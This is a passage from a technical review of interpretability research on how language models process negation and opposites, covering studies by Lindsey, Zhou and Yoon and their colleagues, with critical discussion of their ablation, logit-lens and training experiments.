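Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced a related process in more detail in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, completes a request for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They built a substitute for the model's MLP layers out of 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and traced how these features influenced one another. They then checked the main steps by changing features in the original model.

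In the early layers, features at the word "small" represent size. In the middle layers, features at the end of the prompt become active when the model is about to produce an opposite. Together, these activate features for "large", while separate features track the language of the prompt and select the right word in that language.

Lindsey and colleagues could change each of the three ingredients separately:

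- When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a word similar to "small".
- When they replaced the features for the size of "small" with features for the temperature of "hot", it gave an opposite of "hot".
- When they replaced the language features, it answered in a different language.

The features for opposites and synonyms taken from English prompts also worked in French and Chinese. The model therefore seems to represent the request for an opposite separately from the word it applies to, which is good evidence that it combines separate parts. However, to get synonyms, Lindsey and colleagues had to make the synonym features six times as active as they are in an ordinary request for a synonym. The change began to work at about four times that level.

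Their method also misses a crucial step because it treats attention patterns as fixed, while the features for opposites seem to help produce "large" by changing what attention heads attend to. The post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* describes attention heads in several other models that turn "hot" into "cold" and "true" into "false". A similar head could supply the missing step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, though this is a guess. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present successful cases.

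Negation differs from finding an opposite. "Large" is only a contrary of "small", so a model that replaced "not small" with "large" would be wrong about a medium-sized room. Negation also applies where there is no obvious opposite, as in "The train did not leave at six". Zhou and colleagues describe a representation of "not gas" that promotes both liquids and solids, whereas a request for the opposite of "small" leads towards "large".

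"Unhappy" is closer to an opposite than "not happy" is, because it excludes the middle of the scale, as an opposite does. The circuit may therefore be a better model for "un-" than for "not". It fits "hopeless" less well, since the opposite of "hope" is perhaps "despair", and a person can lack hope without despairing. However, the features for opposites might play no part in reading a sentence such as "Chris is unhappy", because Lindsey and colleagues explicitly asked for an opposite and this sentence contains no such request.

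Ordinary usage makes negating a word and retrieving its opposite harder to separate in experiments. People often take "not happy" to mean "unhappy", so features for opposites could become active on "not happy" even in a model that distinguishes the two meanings. Hénot-Mortier notes in *Shallowly accurate but deeply confused* that this inference is weaker when "not" applies to a negative adjective, especially one with a visible negative affix. "Not unhappy" is therefore less likely to suggest "happy", so it is a better test of which operation a model is performing.

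## How models compute "not Y"

A model can complete "The opposite of small is" by finding one word, but "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" has many good completions and some plausible wrong ones, such as "frog". Zhou and colleagues traced how models handle prompts of the form "X that is not Y is", where X is a broad class such as animals and Y is a property the answer must lack.

### Why adding up the words fails

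Models can complete many factual sentences by adding up the effects of individual words. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", "Colosseum" and "country" each raise the score of "Italy", and neither has to change the other's effect.

"Not" can't contribute in this way. It goes with any concept, so it has no answers of its own to promote. Suppose "amphibian" puts the logit of "frog" 4 points above that of "dog", while "mammal" puts "dog" 4 points above "frog". Let n be the fixed amount that "not" adds to the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "frog". To get both negated sentences right, a model would need:

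not an amphibian: −4 + n > 0, so n must be more than 4

not a mammal: 4 + n < 0, so n must be less than −4

No number satisfies both conditions. The effect of "not" must depend on the word it applies to, so the model has to combine the two before it can choose an answer.

Zhou and colleagues consider two ways a model might compute "not Y". Under the suppression hypothesis, the model promotes words that fit X, such as the names of animals, and then lowers the scores of those with property Y, such as "frog" and "toad". Under the construction hypothesis, the model first builds a representation of "not Y" as a whole. That representation and X then promote suitable answers, such as "dog".

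Earlier research gives each hypothesis some support. Zhou and colleagues cite several studies that found attention heads that lower the scores of the words they attend to, as suppression would require. In support of the other hypothesis, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) breaks the output of MLP layers into small updates and finds that many promote a recognisable concept.

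Researchers can't tell from the model's answers which hypothesis is right, because lowering the logit of "frog" by 2 and raising the logit of "dog" by 2 change the difference between the two logits by the same amount. They have to examine what happens before the output.

### Sensitive to "not", but often wrong

Zhou and colleagues wrote 81 questions by hand about subjects such as animals, countries, materials and operating systems, then used GPT-4 to bring the total to 162. They put each question into four templates, which gave 648 entries. Each entry contains two prompts and their answers. For example, the answer to "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" is "frog", and the answer to the same prompt with "not" instead of "indeed" is "dog".

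Negative accuracy is the share of "not" prompts for which the right answer has a higher logit than the wrong one. Only these two answer words are compared, so guessing would score about 50%. Positive accuracy is the same measure for the "indeed" prompts.

Sensitivity is easier to achieve. Let d be the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "frog". A model is sensitive on this entry if d is higher with "not" than with "indeed", even if "frog" still comes out ahead. Here are two entries with invented logits:

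| Entry | d with "indeed" | d with "not" | Sensitive | Right answer to the "not" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian: "dog" minus "frog" | 6 − 12 = −6 | 9 − 10 = −1 | yes | no |
| In Asia: "France" minus "Japan" | 7 − 11 = −4 | 10 − 8 = 2 | yes | yes |

On these two entries, sensitivity is 100% and negative accuracy is 50%. In the amphibian example, "frog" drops from about 400 times as probable as "dog" to less than three times as probable. This is a large change, but "frog" is still the more probable word.

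The six models that Zhou and colleagues tested show the same pattern. All are fairly small and had no instruction tuning. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Positive accuracy | Negative accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 |
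| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 |

The choice of answers explained part of the low negative accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues averaged the logits of several right and several wrong answers to each prompt, negative accuracy rose in every model, to between 53% and 64%, but was still far below positive accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues conclude from the high sensitivity that some part of each model processes negation correctly, but the scores alone are weak evidence for this. With "indeed", the models strongly favour "frog", so anything that makes them less certain will raise d. "Not" might make them less certain because negated sentences are harder to continue, without the models using the fact that dogs aren't amphibians.

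Zhou and colleagues repeated the test 500 times with random words in place of the two answers, and no repetition produced as large an average shift as the real answers did. But this doesn't rule out a loss of certainty as the explanation, because random words have no large gap between them to begin with, so a loss of certainty would hardly affect them.

The word "indeed" makes the two prompts more alike in form, but it is emphatic and fairly unusual in such sentences, so some of the difference may be due to "indeed" rather than "not". *NegNLI-BR* (2026), a set of tests in Brazilian Portuguese, eases this concern somewhat. It found that negations that matter to the meaning change models' internal vectors differently than neutral filler words do.

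### From "not" to an answer in Llama-3.1-8B

Zhou and colleagues examined the internal processing of two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and got broadly similar results for both. The account below describes Llama, which has 32 layers.

Since "not" comes before "amphibian", an attention head has to carry information about "not" forward. To find out by which layer this happens, Zhou and colleagues collected the vectors at the last token of Y from both versions of each prompt. They reduced each vector to two numbers and trained a linear classifier to tell "not" from "indeed". By layer 4, the classifier was almost always right on entries it had not seen.

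Changing "indeed" to "not" moved the reduced vectors for different Ys in roughly the same direction, as if the model added one "not" vector to whatever Y was. This resembles the proposal that an affix adds a fixed shift to its base.

A fixed shift can't select the right answer by itself, for the reason given above, but later layers that do more than add can use it. For instance, a neuron in an MLP layer might activate only when "not" and "amphibian" together push its input above a threshold that neither would reach alone. The model could then treat "not an amphibian" differently from "not a mammal", even though "not" adds the same vector to both.

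The combined information still has to reach the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. To find the attention layers that move it there, Zhou and colleagues used patching. They replaced the attention output of a few neighbouring layers at the last position of a "not" prompt with the output from the "indeed" prompt, and counted how often a right answer became wrong.

Such a change may occur either because the model lost the information about "not an amphibian" or because the copied output added support for "frog". Zhou and colleagues therefore also used their own method, attention-sink ablation, which removes information without adding any.

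The weights an attention head gives to the tokens in a text always add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve must still put its weight somewhere. It usually puts most of it on the first token, a marker with no meaningful content. The ablation makes use of this by letting a head attend only to that marker and the current token. If a head gives 0.7 of its weight to the marker, 0.1 to the current token and 0.2 to "amphibian", the ablation changes these weights to 0.875, 0.125 and 0. In Llama, the last token of the prompt already gave about 80% of its attention to the marker and itself on average, so the ablation should disturb the model less than deleting the heads' output would.

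Both methods pointed to the middle of the network. Accuracy fell sharply when Zhou and colleagues applied the ablation to a few layers around layer 14. Accuracy rose when they applied it around layer 17, and applying it to much later layers made little difference.

Other studies also place the important steps in the middle layers or somewhat later. *How Language Models Compute Negation* (2026) tested Gemma-3 and Qwen3 on factual statements. It found that negation first merges with information about the relation, then reaches the last position in middle-to-late layers.

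In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) link negation to heads in layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. They measured how a word's probability changes between an affirmative and a negated sentence, and counted an increase after negation as correct. Switching off the chosen heads made this score worse on their own sentences but slightly better on an outside set of 360 pairs. The heads clearly influence the model's response to "not", but it's hard to tell whether they help.

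Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of the attention layers around layer 14 of Llama. The output promoted "solid" when Y was "gas", "America" when Y was "in Asia", and "inland" when Y was "located near the ocean". These examples fit construction, because the promoted tokens describe what is left once Y is excluded.

Finally, Zhou and colleagues looked for MLP layers that turn this information into an answer. They scored each layer by:

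contribution to d with "not" − contribution to d with "indeed"

If a layer added 1.5 to d in the "not" prompt and subtracted 0.5 from it in the "indeed" prompt, its score would be 2. They then repeated the calculation, replacing the "indeed" prompt with a copy of the "not" prompt whose attention was ablated, and kept the layers that ranked in the top ten both times, roughly layers 17 to 25.

They then used sparse autoencoders to break the output of these layers into features. For materials that are not gases at room temperature, a feature in layer 22 promoted "metal", "silver" and "metallic". For operating systems that are not open source, a feature in layer 21 promoted "Windows" and ".exe".

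### How strong the case for construction is

Zhou and colleagues tried to measure how common such examples are, since a few well-chosen ones could be misleading. For every "not" prompt, they took the attention output at the last position in layers 10 to 18 and listed the ten tokens that each layer promoted most. They then asked another language model, gpt-oss-120b, to pick out the tokens that were evidence of "not Y".

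It found at least one in more than 80% of the examples. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the exercise with the tokens that each layer lowered most, the labelling model found words related to Y in more than 30%, such as "Europeans" and "european" for "Europe". Both kinds of evidence were most common at layer 14. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model uses both mechanisms and that construction is more important.

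The 80% figure is less impressive than it sounds. Nine layers with ten tokens each give the labelling model 90 chances to find a match, and one is enough. If it wrongly accepted only 1% of unrelated tokens, and the errors were independent, it would still find a match in about 60% of examples:

1 − 0.99^90 ≈ 0.60

With an error rate of 2%, the figure would be 84%. The true effect would be smaller because neighbouring layers often promote the same tokens, but this rule can easily produce a high total.

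The instructions also allowed some generous matches, with words from which few people would guess the concept. The labelling model was supposed to leave out doubtful tokens, but the worked example for "not biodegradable" accepted "commercial", on the grounds that it could suggest something unnatural, and "Remaining", which could suggest something that doesn't decompose.

Zhou and colleagues don't report having labelled the "indeed" prompts, and that comparison would help a great deal. "Solid" and "gas" are both states of matter, so "solid" might also be among the promoted tokens for "indeed a gas". If it were, its appearance after "not" would not be evidence of negation. The matches peak at layer 14, where the ablation also did most harm, which is some evidence that they are more than labelling errors. But this layer may promote more recognisable words than its neighbours whatever the prompt.

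The difference between 80% and 30% is a poor measure of how much each mechanism contributes. Suppose layer 14 lowers the logit of "frog" by 3, but lowers the logits of ten unrelated word fragments by 5. "Frog" would not be on the list, so the example would count as having no suppression, even though a drop of 3 could decide the answer. There are also far more words for places outside Asia than for Asia itself, so a match for "not in Asia" is easier to find. A fairer comparison would measure how far the logits of suitable answers rise and how far those of unsuitable answers fall.

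A model can also suppress an answer without actively lowering its score. If a head normally raises the score of "frog" when it attends to "amphibian", it could attend less to "amphibian" after "not", and so raise "frog" less. Words for amphibians then wouldn't have to be among the lowest-scoring tokens. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of suppression in a rival account, based on tests of factual knowledge, logical reasoning and questions about images.

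It is also unclear whether the model uses the words that the logit lens reveals. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining such methods to non-experts, warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest in a middle layer. The ablation shows that Llama needs something that attention carries around layer 14, and the logit lens shows that the output of those layers often promotes suitable words. Neither result shows that the model needs those words to be promoted. Researchers could test this by copying the output of those layers for "not in Asia" into a prompt about "not in Europe" and checking whether the model's answers change to fit "not in Asia".

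The evidence from the later MLP layers is even more limited. Zhou and colleagues examined about 20 prompts by hand, with around 50 features for each. For 8 of the prompts, they found a total of 13 interpretable features that promoted a suitable answer. For the other prompts, either the features couldn't be interpreted or the autoencoder's reconstruction error accounted for the effect. They don't report switching off any of the 13 features to see whether the answer changed.

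A feature that promotes "metal" and "silver" probably represents metals rather than negation, and would presumably be useful for "a shiny material" too. Such features are evidence that the model promotes particular answers at this stage, as construction predicts, but the model must have computed the negation earlier.

Even if the model constructs a meaning for "not Y", that meaning may be only an opposite of Y. The labelling model was instructed to accept antonyms and anything else incompatible with Y, so a model that always replaced "not gas" with "solid", ignoring liquids, would count as constructing a negated meaning. It would also answer many of these prompts correctly, since a solid such as iron isn't a gas.

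### Late attention that favours "frog"

Llama's negative accuracy is low even though its middle layers may contain the right information. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to what they call shortcut attention heads, which promote words associated with Y whether or not "not" comes before it. For example, such a head would raise the score of "frog" when "amphibian" appears in the prompt.

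To test this, they applied attention-sink ablation to all the attention layers from a chosen point to the end of the model. They tried every starting point and reported the one that gave the highest negative accuracy, counting the first layer as 1:

| Model | Negative accuracy, unchanged | Negative accuracy, late attention ablated | Best starting layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 50.5 | 67.8 | 17 of 32 |
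| Qwen2.5 | 57.6 | 65.4 | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7 | 64.2 | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma-2 | 49.7 | 66.1 | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 45.2 | 65.9 | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0 | 68.7 | 21 of 32 |

Blocking the later layers' access to most of the prompt made all six models better at negation, although it would normally make a model worse. Positive accuracy stayed close to its usual level. This is the best evidence in the study that the models' later attention hurts their performance on these prompts. It also makes it less likely that "not" merely reduces the models' certainty, because a model that was only unsure would not be expected to do better than chance after this change.

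The size of the gains is less certain, because Zhou and colleagues chose the best starting layer using the same questions they used to report the score. With 162 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of up to 4 percentage points, and picking the best of about 30 results favors scores that are high by chance. This is very unlikely to explain Llama's 17-point gain, but the Qwen models' gains of about 8 points are less certain. Choosing the layer on half of the questions and testing it on the other half would avoid this bias.

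Late attention accounts for less than half of the errors. Llama was wrong on 49.5% of the "not" prompts before the ablation and 32.2% afterwards, so about two-thirds of the errors remained. In Qwen2.5, more than four-fifths remained. Some of the remaining errors may reflect an unlucky choice of answer, but others probably arise because the model never processed the negation well enough.

The word "heads" is also more precise than the experiment, which restricted every attention head in up to 16 layers at once. Zhou and colleagues did not isolate the individual heads that promote "frog", though the test on small groups of layers narrows their location in Llama to around layer 17. "Shortcut" is an interpretation too. The same heads may be useful in the "indeed" prompts, where "frog" is the right answer, so they could be doing ordinary factual recall that ignores "not".

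Zhou and colleagues also tried skipping the later layers by using the logit lens to read an answer from a middle layer. This helped less, especially in Llama, where accuracy reached only 53.6%. One likely reason is that this method also skips the later MLP layers, which seem to promote suitable answers.

A negative accuracy of about 50% could mean that a model is guessing, or that it strongly favours the wrong answer and negation only partly overcomes this. To decide between these explanations, Zhou and colleagues tested versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its training. An untrained model should score about 50%, because it has not yet learned to favour either word. OLMo-2's negative accuracy fell steeply early in training, then rose again and levelled off.

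Guessing would not produce such a fall. The early model must have favoured answers like "frog" even after "not", presumably because it had learned that frogs go with amphibians before it had learned to make enough use of "not". It was still sensitive to negation early on. The curve is consistent with a shortcut that negation later competes with, but it doesn't show that the shortcut lies in attention, since Zhou and colleagues did not trace particular components through training.

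### Whether the account extends to "unhappy"

All of these experiments used a separate negative word. Zhou and colleagues leave words such as "unhappy", "seldom" and "nobody" to future work.

The earliest step is the most likely to differ between "unhappy" and "not happy", because attention has nothing to carry forwards if "unhappy" is a single token. The later steps might still be the same, since a vector for "unhappy" could pass through the same middle layers as one for "not happy" and promote similar answers. Tariq and colleagues report features that respond to both "un-" and "no", which gives some reason to check.

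The shortcut may be weaker for affixes too. In "a person who is not happy", a late head can attend to "happy" and promote words such as "smiling". If "unhappy" is one token, the prompt has no separate "happy" for that head to attend to. Llama might then make fewer errors with "unhappy" than with "not happy", even if it represented both meanings equally well. Running the same prompts with synonymous pairs, such as "not married" and "unmarried", would test this.

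## Why models give the answer that a negated question rules out

Many models answer "Madrid" when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" The question should be easy for a model that knows Madrid is the capital, since any other city is a correct answer. Yoon and colleagues tested eight models on questions like this, then examined the internals of four of them.

### How often models repeat the original answer

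Yoon and colleagues took questions from six existing benchmarks, two each on facts, logical reasoning and images. They negated each question with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", for example turning "What is the capital of India?" into "What is never the capital of India?" A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, removed versions that were ungrammatical or ambiguous, or that changed more than the negation, leaving 105,048 examples. None tests an affix such as un- or -less.

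Kim, Koo and Lim point out in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* that in earlier tests, a model might have answered a negated question wrongly because it didn't know the fact, not because of the negation. To address this, a model's answer to a negated question counted only if the model had answered the original question correctly. Among the questions that counted, the models repeated their original answer between 37.4% and 71.1% of the time.

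| Model | Original questions answered correctly | Changed answer under negation | Repeated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-27B | 44.8 | 62.6 | 37.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 60.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2 | 52.9 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 48.0 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 41.9 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| OLMo 3-7B | 32.4 | 46.0 | 54.0 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 32.6 | 39.1 | 60.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 39.3 | 28.9 | 71.1 |

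When the models did change their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

Repetition was more common when a model was more confident in its original answer, although the strength of this link varied between models. It was also more common when the original answer was the model's most frequent answer to negated questions of that type. Suppose a model usually answers "Paris" when asked what is not the capital of some country. That answer is correct for Spain, but the model is likely to give it for France too. Yoon and colleagues found this pattern in 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark that they could compare.

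The open models picked the most probable token at every step, but the paper doesn't report any reasoning settings for GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5. If these two models had to answer immediately, they couldn't first check "Madrid" against the "not" and replace it. Their scores of 48.0% and 60.3% may therefore understate how well they handle such questions in ordinary use.

### Is the question too odd?

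A model trained to be helpful might take the "not" in "What is not the capital of Spain?" for a typing error and answer "Madrid", as a person might. *Contrary to Expectations*, a study of how people process negation, assumes that negation sounds natural when it denies something people expected, as in "Contrary to expectations, John hasn't eaten the soup." The question about Spain denies no expectation, and it is hard to imagine why anyone would ask it.

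The filtering would not have removed such questions, because Yoon and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Luna to judge grammar and ignore naturalness. They also don't report how people answer these questions, so we can't compare the models' scores with a human score.

There is some evidence against this objection. One of the factual benchmarks, RippleEdits, uses unfinished sentences that someone could easily write, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not". If oddness were the main problem, models should do better on these than on PopQA, the benchmark with questions about capitals, but all eight models did worse. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer 51.0% of the time on RippleEdits and 66.3% on PopQA, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so 43.6% and 55.3% of the time. However, the two benchmarks cover different facts, and an unfinished sentence may be an odd thing to send to a chat model.

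A better test would include a reason for wanting a wrong answer. For example, a teacher writing a quiz might ask for a wrong option to go with "What is the capital of Spain?" If a model still answered "Madrid", it would be very unlikely to have treated the negation as the user's mistake.

### A shared direction for negation

Yoon and colleagues studied what "not" changes by comparing the vectors at the last token of each original prompt and its negated version. They used only cases where the model had successfully changed its answer, and did most of this work on Gemma 3-12B.

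Subtracting the original vector from the negated one gives the change that negation causes. Yoon and colleagues compared these changes across questions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. At layer 22, the average similarity between each change and the mean change was 0.853, so "not" moves the vector in much the same direction whether the question is about a capital city or the colour of a shirt.

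Subtracting the mean change from the vectors of negated prompts made Gemma 3-12B return to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases at the best layer. The model therefore uses some information in the direction of that change, which a probe alone could not have shown.

The effect was much smaller in other families of models. This table gives results at one fixed layer for each model.

| Model | Original answer returned, no change to vectors | Original answer returned, direction removed |
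|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 13.8% | 40.1% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 4.6% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.1% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 19.6% | 19.7% |

The table uses layer 24 for Llama, but the effect on Llama's preferences was greatest at layer 13, so the Llama result is weaker evidence against a shared direction than it appears. Even so, the evidence for a shared direction comes mainly from the two Gemma models.

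It is also unclear how much of the direction represents negation. Every negated prompt contains an extra expression, and most are unusual questions, so the mean change will include the model's response to both. Repeating the experiment with a neutral word, as in "What is really the capital of Spain?", would help to separate these effects from negation.

Yoon and colleagues also traced how information about "not" reaches the end of the prompt. They measured each step by its effect on the gap between two answers, which is the log-probability of the new answer minus that of the original answer. This gap works like a difference between logits. For example, if the gap is −4 for the original question and 2 for the negated one, negation adds 6. An intervention that lowers the gap from 2 to 0.5 undoes 1.5 of those 6 points, or 25% of the effect.

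Blocking the effect of "not" on words such as "the capital of" in layers 8 to 11 undid 15.1%. Blocking what those words pass to the last token in layers 22 to 25 undid 21.9%. The direct route from "not" to the last token accounted for only 1.3%. The model therefore seems to combine "not" with the kind of thing requested before it selects an answer.

### Three changes in the later layers

This shared direction, like the "not" vector that Zhou and colleagues found, can't select an answer by itself. Yoon and colleagues describe three later changes that turn the direction into an answer.

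Negation weakens the model's retrieval of the original answer. In the ordinary question, some attention heads read from "Spain" and raise the score of "Madrid". After "not", they read less from "Spain". In one head in layer 31, the share of attention on the words that identify the answer fell from 36.3% to 8.6%. The information at those words changed much less, so the model seems to keep it but use it less. When Yoon and colleagues restored what this head normally reads from those words, they undid only 0.8% of the effect of negation. Restoring the full output of five selected heads undid 21.4%, compared with 2.1% for random heads.

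Other attention heads attend more to words that indicate the category of the answer, such as "the capital of". In an example about colours, the logit lens showed one of these heads promoting "color", "colour" and "pigment". Yoon and colleagues conclude that such heads keep the answer within the right category, which would explain why models rarely answer the question about Spain with something that isn't a city.

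Their own figures make the role of one of these heads less clear. Removing it made the original answer more than four times as probable and the new answer about 40% less probable. If the head only supported the category, removing it should have made every answer in the category less probable, including the original one. The head apparently also helps to make the original answer less probable.

Finally, neurons in the MLP layers promote particular candidates, such as "Paris". Within a category, they tend to promote the same candidates whatever the original answer was. Restoring 256 selected neurons to their values for the original question undid 24.7% of the effect, compared with 0.1% for random neurons. Restoring the five heads as well undid 35.2%, so most of the effect must come from elsewhere.

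"Promotion" describes only part of what these neurons do. When Yoon and colleagues doubled the neurons' response to negation, the log-probability of the original answer fell by 8.26 and that of the new answer fell by 1.06. The new answer became more likely relative to the original only because the original's log-probability fell further.

Together, these changes could explain why a model gives the ruled-out answer when that answer is also its favourite. When the model reads less from "Spain", it raises the probability of "Madrid" less, but it also uses less of the information that identifies Madrid as the answer to avoid. It then falls back on a city it often gives. If the question is about France and that city is Paris, nothing in this process reliably stops the model from saying "Paris".

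### What goes wrong when a model repeats itself

The same changes occur, but more weakly, when Gemma 3-12B repeats its original answer. Attention in the layer 31 head fell from 38.1% to 17.2% in those cases, and to about half that level when negation succeeded.

Yoon and colleagues took 606 cases in which the model had repeated its answer and artificially strengthened the changes. When they stopped five retrieval heads from reading the words that identify the answer, the model still repeated itself in 94.9% of cases. When they doubled the neurons' response, the rate fell to 58.6%, and doing both lowered it to 57.6%. Most of the reduction therefore came from the neurons, although weaker retrieval is the more intuitive part of the account. The other three models repeated themselves in 54% to 67% of cases after the combined intervention.

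The link with confidence is less well explained. Yoon and colleagues argue that the correction fails when it is too weak to overcome the support for the original answer. If the retrieval heads supplied that extra support, they should contribute more to the original answer when the model later repeats it. But in three of the models the difference was indistinguishable from zero, and in Gemma 3-4B the heads contributed less in those cases. The extra support may come from another part of the model, which nobody has identified.

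### Training a stronger correction

Yoon and colleagues used this diagnosis to design a training method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, or ALiT. It takes the change that "not" already makes to a model's logits and exaggerates it:

target logit = original logit + β × (negated logit − original logit)

The number β controls the exaggeration. With invented logits for the question about Spain, the calculation looks like this:

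| Token | Original question | Negated question | Change | Target if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | 12 | 10 | −2 | 8 |
| Barcelona | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Paris | 8 | 9.5 | +1.5 | 11 |

Negation moves the logits in the right direction here, but "Madrid" still comes first, with 10. ALiT requires another token to beat "Madrid" by as much as "Madrid" beat its closest rival on the original question, which is 12 − 9 = 3. For "Paris", the lead is:

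(8 + 1.5β) − (12 − 2β) = 3.5β − 4

This reaches 3 when β is 2. "Barcelona" would need β to be 3, and the method uses the smallest value that works, up to a limit of 20.

A more confident model gets a stronger correction. If "Madrid" started at 15.5 and fell to 13.5, the required lead would be 6.5 and β would have to be 4. The targets would then be 7.5 for "Madrid" and 14 for "Paris".

Training converts the target logits into probabilities and teaches the model to match them for the first token of its answer. A separate penalty discourages changes to its answers to ordinary questions. Nobody has to write alternative answers, because the targets come from the model's own logits.

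Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B on PopQA. The share of changed answers rose from 58.1% to 96.6% on new PopQA questions and from 46.9% to 85.0% on the other five benchmarks. At least 97% of the changed answers were still of the right kind. The model's average on four tests of general ability fell slightly, from 78.0% to 77.7%.

Simpler methods also stopped most of the repetition, but they had side effects. With two methods that penalised the original answer, only 54% and 43% of the changed answers on PopQA were in the right category. Ordinary training on alternative answers did as well as ALiT on both measures of changed answers, but a single answer then made up, on average, 92% of the model's replies within a category on PopQA.

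ALiT is therefore a better compromise, but its success is weak evidence for the diagnosis behind it, because ordinary training reduced repetition just as much without relying on that diagnosis. The five other benchmarks use the same four negative expressions, so they test whether the gains carry over to new subjects but not whether they carry over to more natural uses of negation.

Even with ALiT, the model often kept its original answer when that answer was also its favourite. In these cases, ALiT raised the share of changed answers only from 34.2% to 40.2%, although ordinary training lowered it to 18.8%. For other questions, ALiT raised the share from 53.2% to 67.1%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall rates of 85.0% and 96.6%, which should lie between the rates for the two groups. The breakdown must cover different questions or weight them differently.

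### Agreement from one study and confusion from another

The workshop study *How Language Models Compute Negation* supports part of this account. It also found that models combine "not" with the relation in the question, such as "capital of", before the information reaches the last token. Later layers then move away from the original answer, partly by attending less to the subject, such as "Spain". The study used Gemma 3 and Qwen3 on factual prompts, so its models and task overlap with those of Yoon and colleagues. It is a useful check on their method, but it doesn't show that the account holds for other kinds of model or sentence.

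The study of GPT-2 Small by Al Mofael and colleagues is much harder to interpret, mainly because of how it scores negation:

score = log-probability of a word after the affirmative text − log-probability of the same word after the negated text

If the probability of "France" drops from 40% after "Paris is the capital of" to 10% after "Paris is not the capital of", the score is about 1.4. Al Mofael and colleagues count every positive score as a failure, but this drop is what we would want, because "France" makes the negated sentence false.

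On their sentences about capitals, they report a failure rate of 100% and an average score of 2.04. The target is probably the word that makes the affirmative sentence true. If so, GPT-2 made that word about 7.7 times less probable after the negation, which would suggest that the model responds to "not" every time. Counting this drop as a failure would make sense only for words that truthfully complete the negated sentence.

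The sign also affects what the attention heads appear to do. Switching off the selected heads raised the score on the study's own sentences, so Al Mofael and colleagues conclude that these heads help the model process negation. With the sign reversed, the heads would be making GPT-2 less responsive to "not", more like the shortcut heads that Zhou and colleagues describe. Al Mofael and colleagues suggest something close to this when they say that the heads may favour affirmative statements.

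Reversing the sign still doesn't make the results consistent. On the outside set of 360 pairs, switching off the same heads lowered the score from 0.762 to 0.755. This is the opposite of the effect on their own sentences, but a change of 0.007 alters the ratio between the two probabilities by less than 1%, which is probably too small to mean much. GPT-2 Small may also be a poor choice for this question, since Tariq and colleagues found that it performed close to chance on artificial logic tasks.

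### Why two careful studies disagree

Zhou and colleagues conclude that models mainly construct a meaning for "not Y", whereas Yoon and colleagues emphasise that models suppress the original answer and promote a favourite. Both groups found some suppression and some promotion, so they disagree mostly about what models promote and which process matters more.

The tasks probably account for much of this. "Not a gas" leaves a few familiar possibilities, one of which "solid" describes well, while "not the capital of Spain" leaves nearly every city. No word or obvious concept covers that group, so the logit lens would show little even if a model constructed a representation of it. A model can also answer the question by naming almost any familiar city, so it has less need to work out what the negated phrase covers.

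The two studies also measure suppression differently. Zhou and colleagues looked for it among the words whose scores a layer lowered most, so their count could miss the kind Yoon and colleagues found, in which attention heads read less from "Spain".

The log-probabilities that Yoon and colleagues report support suppression less clearly than their description suggests. Returning the selected heads and neurons to their original values raised the log-probability of the original answer by 4.94 and lowered that of the new answer by 4.55. This suggests that the components promote the new answer about as much as they suppress the old one. But the two changes aren't independent, because probabilities must add up to 100%. If an intervention raises "Madrid" from 1% to 90%, "Paris" must fall from 80% to at most 10%, even if its own logit hasn't changed. Changes in the logits would be more informative.

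Differences between models may also contribute to the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B before instruction tuning, while Yoon and colleagues worked mainly on instruction-tuned Gemma 3. The studies nearly overlap only on Llama-3.1-8B, which Yoon and colleagues tested in its instruction-tuned version and where their evidence for a shared direction was weakest. Running both sets of prompts on both versions of Llama would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the tasks.

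The two explanations of wrong answers overlap. According to Zhou and colleagues, late attention heads promote "frog" after "amphibian" whether or not the prompt contains "not". Yoon and colleagues say that the heads promoting the original answer do respond to "not", but too weakly. A head that still gives 17% of its attention to "Spain" after the negation would fit either description.

Zhou and colleagues fixed about a third of Llama's errors by restricting all attention in the second half of the model, but Yoon and colleagues fixed about 3% of the errors in their version of Llama by restricting only what five heads read from certain words. Either the harmful attention is spread over many more heads, or it matters more for questions about categories such as amphibians.

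### What people do with "not"

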